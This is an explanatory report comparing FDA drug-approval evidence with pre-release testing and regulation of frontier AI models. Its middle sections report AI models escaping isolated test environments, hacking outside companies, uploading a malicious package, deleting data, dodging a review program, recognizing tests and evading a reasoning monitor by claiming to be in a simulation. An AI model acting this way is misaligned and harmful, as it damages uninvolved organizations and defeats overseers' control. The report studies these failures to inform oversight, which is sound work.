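The value of the missing drugs is even harder to estimate. Peltzman used demand to estimate a drug's worth, assuming that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. But a patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway, which is why trials need a comparison group. The FDA applied the new efficacy standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years. Peltzman reached the same conclusion when he checked his results against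 expert ratings of drugs, but his calculation leaves out any injuries that the law prevented. The evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs is much stronger than the evidence that it left patients worse off overall.

The FDA's review deadlines provide evidence on the opposite error, approving drugs that turn out to be unsafe. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviews, and in return the FDA aims to finish 90% of them on time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15% later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with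 5% of the 226 others.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that priority drugs still under review were eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such surge before the deadlines existed. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The study suggests that reviewers under pressure spend too little time on the final discussion of warnings and risks.

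FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they corrected what they considered errors in the data and added other factors that might explain the pattern. After these changes, the link with deadlines was no longer statistically significant.

One such explanation is that difficult cases take longer, so more of them are decided close to the deadline. Downing and colleagues found some support for this. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others. The FDA can decide quickly when the evidence is clear, so speed alone is evidently not the problem.

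*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) shows that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. Difficult cases are a less convincing explanation here, because the time of year does not make a drug harder to assess, although regulators may still choose which applications to hurry. Together, the studies make it likely that a last-minute rush does some harm, but the early estimates of that harm may be too high.

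This matters for the national priority vouchers that the FDA introduced in 2025, which promise selected companies a decision within one or two months. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines can still be worthwhile if patients gain more from earlier access than they lose through mistakes.

### A different standard for each disease

The right balance between the two errors depends on the disease. A patient with a fatal cancer and no other treatment may have little to lose by trying a drug that turns out to be useless. Someone with a milder condition risks side effects for a smaller possible gain. Yet conventional trials allow the same 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug in both cases.

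Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what that chance should be if the aim is to minimize the total harm from both errors. In the 2015 version of the work, Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the expected cost is:

½ × N × (c₁α + c₂β)

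Here N is the number of patients with the disease, α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of rejecting an effective one. c₁ is the harm from side effects per patient, and c₂ is the severity of the disease. Both run from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), and the estimates come from national data on deaths and disability. The full calculation adds the harm to participants who take a useless drug and the harm from delay, because a larger trial keeps an effective drug from everyone else for longer.

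In this calculation, side effects have a harm of 0.07 and pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so rejecting an effective drug for that cancer is about ten times as bad per patient as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer, which has better treatments, has a severity of only 0.05. In the 2019 results, the best α (the accepted chance of approving an ineffective drug) is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

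The recommendation for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs in trials work. If only one in ten did, a 28% threshold would let through about 250 useless drugs for every 100 effective ones. At that success rate, the formula from the 2015 paper gives a threshold of about 4%, close to the one already in use. A more lenient standard could also lower the success rate, because companies would have more reason to put weak drugs into trials.

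## What tests of an AI model before release can and cannot show

Before releasing a model, AI developers test what dangerous things it can do, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. They run nothing like a phase 3 drug trial. Evidence from these tests can affect a developer's decisions. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it tested and strengthened the model's protections.

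### Dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, testers give the model a task that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into a protected computer, and measure how often it succeeds. They usually switch off the model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got around them. A model that still refuses may look weaker than it is, so in some tests OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, which makes the score an upper limit on the model's ability.

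A test result delays release if it crosses a threshold the developer set in advance. Under OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company must not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

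OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must write working attacks on known software flaws. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. When experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

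Neither score measures how many well-protected systems Astra could break into, so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence as a whole met the Critical definition, and concluded that it did.

Success in such a test is more informative than failure. A model that has broken into a browser can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools, a better prompt or more time. It might also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a separate threat.

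### Safeguards

To test safeguards, people and automated programs try to get the model to help with something harmful. They often use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. OpenAI also reuses difficult requests from customers. Testers record how many harmful requests the model refuses and how many harmless ones it refuses by mistake.

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts worked. Real attempts are not independent, since some tricks may always work and others never. OpenAI also uses separate programs, called classifiers, to check for misuse while the model runs, and later looks for suspicious accounts. The refusal rate therefore doesn't measure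 how well the whole system protects against an attacker.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. No percentage automatically determines whether the risk is low enough.

### The model's own conduct

A model can also do harm without a malicious user. Developers test for this by putting the model in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish its task. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and added honeypots, which are tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same test, which suggests such figures depend on what the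 testers count.

Honeypots are artificial, so OpenAI also replays real work. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model continue past conversations, with protections for users' privacy, to estimate how it would behave after launch. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the results of the model's actions instead of letting it change real files. In more than 54,000 replayed coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Astra never tried to get around Auto-Review, a program that checks risky actions, whereas Sol tried to 5% of the time.

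A bad test result can delay a model's use inside the company as well as its release. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, OpenAI's staff could not use Astra as a coding agent until it had passed an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, and a restricted period had ended. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI stopped staff from using another model after it misbehaved during long tasks. The company built new tests from those failures and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

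Outsiders repeat some of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contributed a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 to Anthropic's system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Outside testers have less reason than the developer to play down a bad result, but they usually depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

### From research to staff use to release

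In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Move | New risk | Evidence and protection before the move |
|---|---|---|
| Research to staff use | The model can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model; classifiers against cyber and biological misuse |
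| Staff use to release | Many more users and tasks, including users who want to do harm | Further safety tests; automated attacks on safeguards; outside tests for the most capable models; a check of warnings from staff use |

OpenAI isolates models during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Monitoring matters more once staff start using a model. A model that writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it, so OpenAI also tests whether a model's reasoning reveals such plans.

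Like the small first release in the economic models, use by staff produces evidence from real tasks while few people have access. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release, but unlike a drug company, it makes that decision itself.

### Safety cases

A list of test results does not explain why a model is safe enough. A safety case tries to explain this through a structured argument, with evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain large training runs. But the company calls full safety cases an aspiration. New and complex behavior can appear at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of a safety case for a nuclear plant.

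Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a similar structure. It makes eight claims about misaligned models. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehavior it knows about will do little harm, and that severe misbehavior across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims cover what would happen if such misbehavior had gone unnoticed, and whether the company has considered the right threats.

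Critics can challenge such an argument one claim at a time. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, from earlier models, deliberately bad training, the actual training process and alignment tests. It says each line makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. If models behave well mainly because they recognize when they are being tested, several of the four could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations.

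### What a clean result leaves open

The rule of three applies to AI tests as it does to drug trials, but only for situations like those tested. If a model completes 300,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar tasks is below one in 100,000. But if 1% of real tasks are unlike anything in the tests, and the model fails on one in 100 of these, its overall failure rate is at least one in 10,000, which is ten times the upper limit suggested by the tests. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

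When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of an earlier model. In September, after assessing several hacking incidents, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 had shown. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Yet the incidents happened in tests of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before release. A test score may not show what a model did to get it, so somebody has to read the records of the test.

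A second limit is that the product keeps changing. Unlike a pill, which contains the same drug in the trial and in the pharmacy, a model has abilities that depend on its instructions, the tools it can use and how many copies work together. OpenAI, for instance, had 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, a far larger setup than ordinary customers use. A developer that adds a new tool after release may need to repeat its tests. Safeguards can also differ between versions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one such model, and a good result in a test of Fable's safeguards does not show that Mythos's safeguards work.

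The tests also don't compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. OpenAI's published results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which can show that Astra writes better attacks than Sol, but not whether companies suffer more break-ins once both attackers and defenders have Astra, or whether programmers who use it get more done.

### Models that recognize a test

Frontier models increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being tested. OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra lists this among the reasons for caution about clean alignment results, and also covers models that reason about how a grader will score them. A model that behaves well only in tests could pass them and still be unsafe after release.

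Researchers look for remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. But models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions, so a lack of such remarks does little to show that a model didn't recognize the test. Replaying real conversations helps because models are less likely to recognize them as tests, but developers may have no real examples of rare and dangerous situations to replay.

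Anthropic's attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident shows how hard test results are to interpret. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on a real network, but they might also mistake a real network for a simulation, as Mythos 5 had done.

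### When testing causes harm

Testing an AI model can harm organizations that, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to take any risk. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into such organizations' systems. The testers had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking abilities, which left isolation from the internet as the main protection.

OpenAI disclosed the first of these cases in July. During an internal hacking test, its models escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components and used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They reached the internet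 through the same service.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and rebuilt its research systems. Training now runs without internet access, and the company uses its strongest models to look for ways out. But on September 20, a research model working on a training task found another gap and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added two more barriers. It also built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

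Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three cases, and the company later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model must find secret text on a target computer. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

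Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realized its mistake. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

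Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

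In a separate case in August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached real organizations during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

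Anthropic has since tightened its test environments and monitoring. Outside partners must meet new requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and METR is investigating the four incidents independently. Anthropic also added exercises that resemble the incidents to its pre-release tests. It then checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught them reliably, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as having no real consequences.

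## Who can require tests of AI models or block their release

No American law requires an AI model, unlike a new drug, to pass a government review before release. Developers decide which tests to run and whether the results are good enough for release. California and the European Union require the largest developers to assess the dangers of their models and report some of what they find, but developers there can still release a model without official approval. The US government has nevertheless delayed one major release by asking, and members of Congress have proposed laws that would let it block others.

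### The rules in December 2026

Laws usually identify the most powerful models by the number of computing operations used to train them, because this is easier to measure than danger. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

| Rule | Who must test | What the tests cover | Who sees the results | Who can say no | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, but developers can volunteer | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Federal agencies, which may share them with the developer | Nobody, under the order itself | None |
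| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above the threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | The public sees a summary | Only the developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same developers | Much the same risks | The public sees a summary | Only the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
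| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Systemic risks, including attacks on safeguards | The European Commission | Nobody before launch, but the Commission can later restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Britain | Nobody | Whatever the developer and the government's institute agree on | The institute and the developer | Only the developer | None |

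### Voluntary tests in the United States

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability matters, so being able to help someone make a dangerous virus, or often ignoring its developer's instructions, would not make a model covered.

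A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the details by its deadline at the start of August.

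The scheme is partly meant to help defenders. A bank that gets a model a few weeks before attackers do can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software. A developer choosing its own partners might easily overlook small organizations such as rural hospitals. The order also tells the government to help these hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

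The benchmark used in these tests is classified, so independent researchers cannot check whether it measures the right abilities. Even developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it applies only to the powers that section 3 creates, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they held up a release.

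### When a request works like a license

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the main evidence that the voluntary system is less voluntary than it looks. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone at launch. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On July 8, Axios reported that the Trump administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

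The Center for American Progress believes government approval is now a formal practice. It also doubts that OpenAI agreed freely, because the company had just seen the administration use export controls against Anthropic. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, similarly concludes that vetting is officially voluntary but the White House makes the final decision on releases.

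The government describes the arrangement as cooperation, and the order supports that description. OpenAI's announcement also referred to a request. The company had commercial reasons to comply, including a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems.

Altman's reaction is good evidence that the request changed the launch, since OpenAI is unlikely to have regretted a delay it had already chosen. It does not show what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. The charge of licensing fits the government's conduct better than it fits the order. The order lets agencies see a model before other partners do, but it doesn't have officials decide whether the model can move from partners to the public. Yet officials cleared GPT-5.6 for that move weeks before the White House had finished the voluntary framework.

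OpenAI might even have been better off with an official license. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants and when to expect an answer, whereas OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no deadline for the government's decision. In August, senators were still asking which officials made decisions about releases, under what legal powers, and how those decisions fitted with the order (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Liccardo published similar questions from members of both parties about the action against Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

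A White House task force has since also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the launch of the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Executive Order 14409 neither requires developers to have an auditor nor sets a penalty for not having one.

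### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which results they would consider concerning, and how they would respond. When they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

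The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds but must then follow them. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities until safeguards are in place, and releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue it. The company can rewrite the framework, but it must publish any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Such a law makes voluntary policies more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

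The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a closely related statute.

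These laws target only very large disasters. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out 100 separate thefts of $20 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act leaves out the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the California and New York laws.

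The state definitions of a reportable incident are also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a company might not have to tell the state about a similar break-in, even if it was a clear warning that the company's tests or containment had failed.

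In November 2026, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The state has not enacted the proposals.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The tests must include attempts to make the model misbehave.

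These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which lets it check the quality of a developer's tests. In California, by contrast, the attorney general can punish a developer for breaking a promise but has no general power to examine a model.

The Commission does not approve models in advance. Developers who sign the code of practice that accompanies the law send officials a report on a new model's risks, usually by the time of launch, and they can launch the model while officials are still reading the report. If officials find a serious problem a month later, they can act against a model that runs on the developer's computers, but they can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

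The act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. It does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to be sealed off but reached the internet. The most serious break-ins of 2026 happened during such tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and in December 2026 the government declined to make these tests compulsory. Australia has proposed its own law, but none is in force yet.

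### Three bills in Congress

In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

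Hashim and colleagues compare the three most developed proposals as of early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
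| Who evaluates | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| How the government can block a model | By withholding approval | By order of the Commerce Secretary | In the July version, by emergency order of the Commerce Secretary |

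Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Its main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that it would keep a model off the market until the government approves it, while the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the government intervenes. American drug law began requiring approval in 1962. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time.

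An approval rule can stop a harmful model even if nobody has noticed the danger, because the developer has to produce evidence first. An emergency power works only if somebody discovers the danger in time and tells an official who can act. But an approval rule delays every covered model, including safe ones.

### How the FRONTIER Act would limit the government

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give officials the power to block a model and would also restrict that power. It had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

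Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

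No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the law had been in force when the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have insisted on a formal order with reasons and an expiry date. Officials could still have asked informally, but OpenAI would have had less reason to fear other measures if it refused.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the government. Under the Act's definitions, the IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO could not block a release itself, but it would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

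This duty would apply only to a company that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A developer that spent $15 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, even if it had the most dangerous model. Its model would still be subject to emergency orders, but the government would have one less source of warning.

The July version treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which triggers a new public report on the model's risks. The developer could publish this report at the same time as the weights, which would be too late because nobody can undo the release.

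According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's November revision of the bill added catastrophic risk from AI that builds more powerful successors, and changed the bill from a limit on state laws to a minimum standard.

### What the SAFE AI Act would add

The SAFE AI Act would reach further into the companies by having government evaluators test a model before staff start using it, as well as before its release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) links the proposal to incidents in which models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Testing before internal use would catch some dangers earlier than a review before release. It would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Evaluators would also have to inspect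 the test environment to prevent such incidents.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require companies to keep meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond those of a drug regulator, which can reject a medicine but does not tell a company how quickly to discover new ones.

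Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, regular government testing would not start until the middle of 2028. Until then, officials would have to rely on the emergency powers, without routine test results to help them decide when to use those powers.

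### Government testers or private ones

All three bills depend on having enough skilled evaluators. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which it considers too small to assess models systematically. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another proposal for compulsory tests, warns that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release.

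A shortage of evaluators could quickly cause delays. If five companies each release four models a year and a team of evaluators needs two months for each model, one team can assess only six of the 20 models a year, so the government would need four teams. With only three, the backlog would grow by two models each year, and officials would have to delay some releases or cut the tests short.

Private evaluators could add testing capacity, which is the premise of the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. But the Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new private industry. An evaluator with five possible customers has a reason to be lenient, because losing one would cost it much of its business.

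The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to counter this. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its license if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate protection. It can keep the license if it identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. Because an evaluator can be punished for missing a danger but not for raising a false alarm, it might report every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which could make the important warnings hard to pick out from the trivial ones.

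Government evaluators avoid the first conflict of interest but have others. Like drug regulators, they may fear blame for a harmful release more than for an unnecessary delay. The government is also a customer of the companies it would judge. A law could reduce both problems by setting deadlines and requiring evaluators to publish their reasons, although the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that rushing to meet them carries its own dangers.

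### The bills' prospects

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats do not have a large enough majority to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Sponsors will need Republican votes, and probably the agreement of a president whose order disclaimed compulsory licensing. The SAFE AI Act is currently the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, is still discussing the revised bill but has not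 formally backed it.

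## Should AI developers have to show benefits before release?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was studying an order that would allow some AI models to be released generally only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Hassett was worried about models like Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in computer networks. The order that Trump signed in June made tests voluntary instead. Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

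Hassett's comparison leaves out that, since 1962, American drug law has also required companies to show that a new drug works. The FDA weighs that benefit against the risks. Chemotherapy can make patients very ill, but the FDA approves it because untreated cancer is usually worse. A rule based only on safety would keep it off the market.

### Three standards for release

A rule for releasing AI models could use any of three standards. An absolute safety standard limits the expected harm, regardless of the benefits. A comparative standard requires that a model be no more dangerous than what people can already get. A net-benefit standard requires that the benefits outweigh the harm.

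A hypothetical model finds security flaws in software. Its developer can release it to everyone or only to security teams it has vetted. General release would bring $50 million a year in benefits, but criminals would also use the model and do $60 million of additional harm. Release to the vetted teams would bring $30 million in benefits and cause $5 million of harm. An older model, already on sale, causes $70 million of harm a year. The absolute standard allows no more than $3 million of harm.

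| Standard | General release | Release to vetted teams | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety (harm of at most $3 million) | Fails: $60 million | Fails: $5 million | Release to nobody |
| Comparative (no more harm than the older model) | Passes: $60 million against $70 million | Passes: $5 million against $70 million | Release to everyone |
| Net benefit (benefits greater than harm) | Fails: −$10 million | Passes: +$25 million | Release to vetted teams only |

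The absolute standard gives up $30 million in benefits to avoid $5 million of harm. The comparative standard allows a general release that leaves society $10 million a year worse off, only because the older model is even worse. Ten developers could each release such a model, and all ten would pass while the total harm grew. The FDA's 510(k) process, which compares new medical devices with older ones, has a similar weakness.

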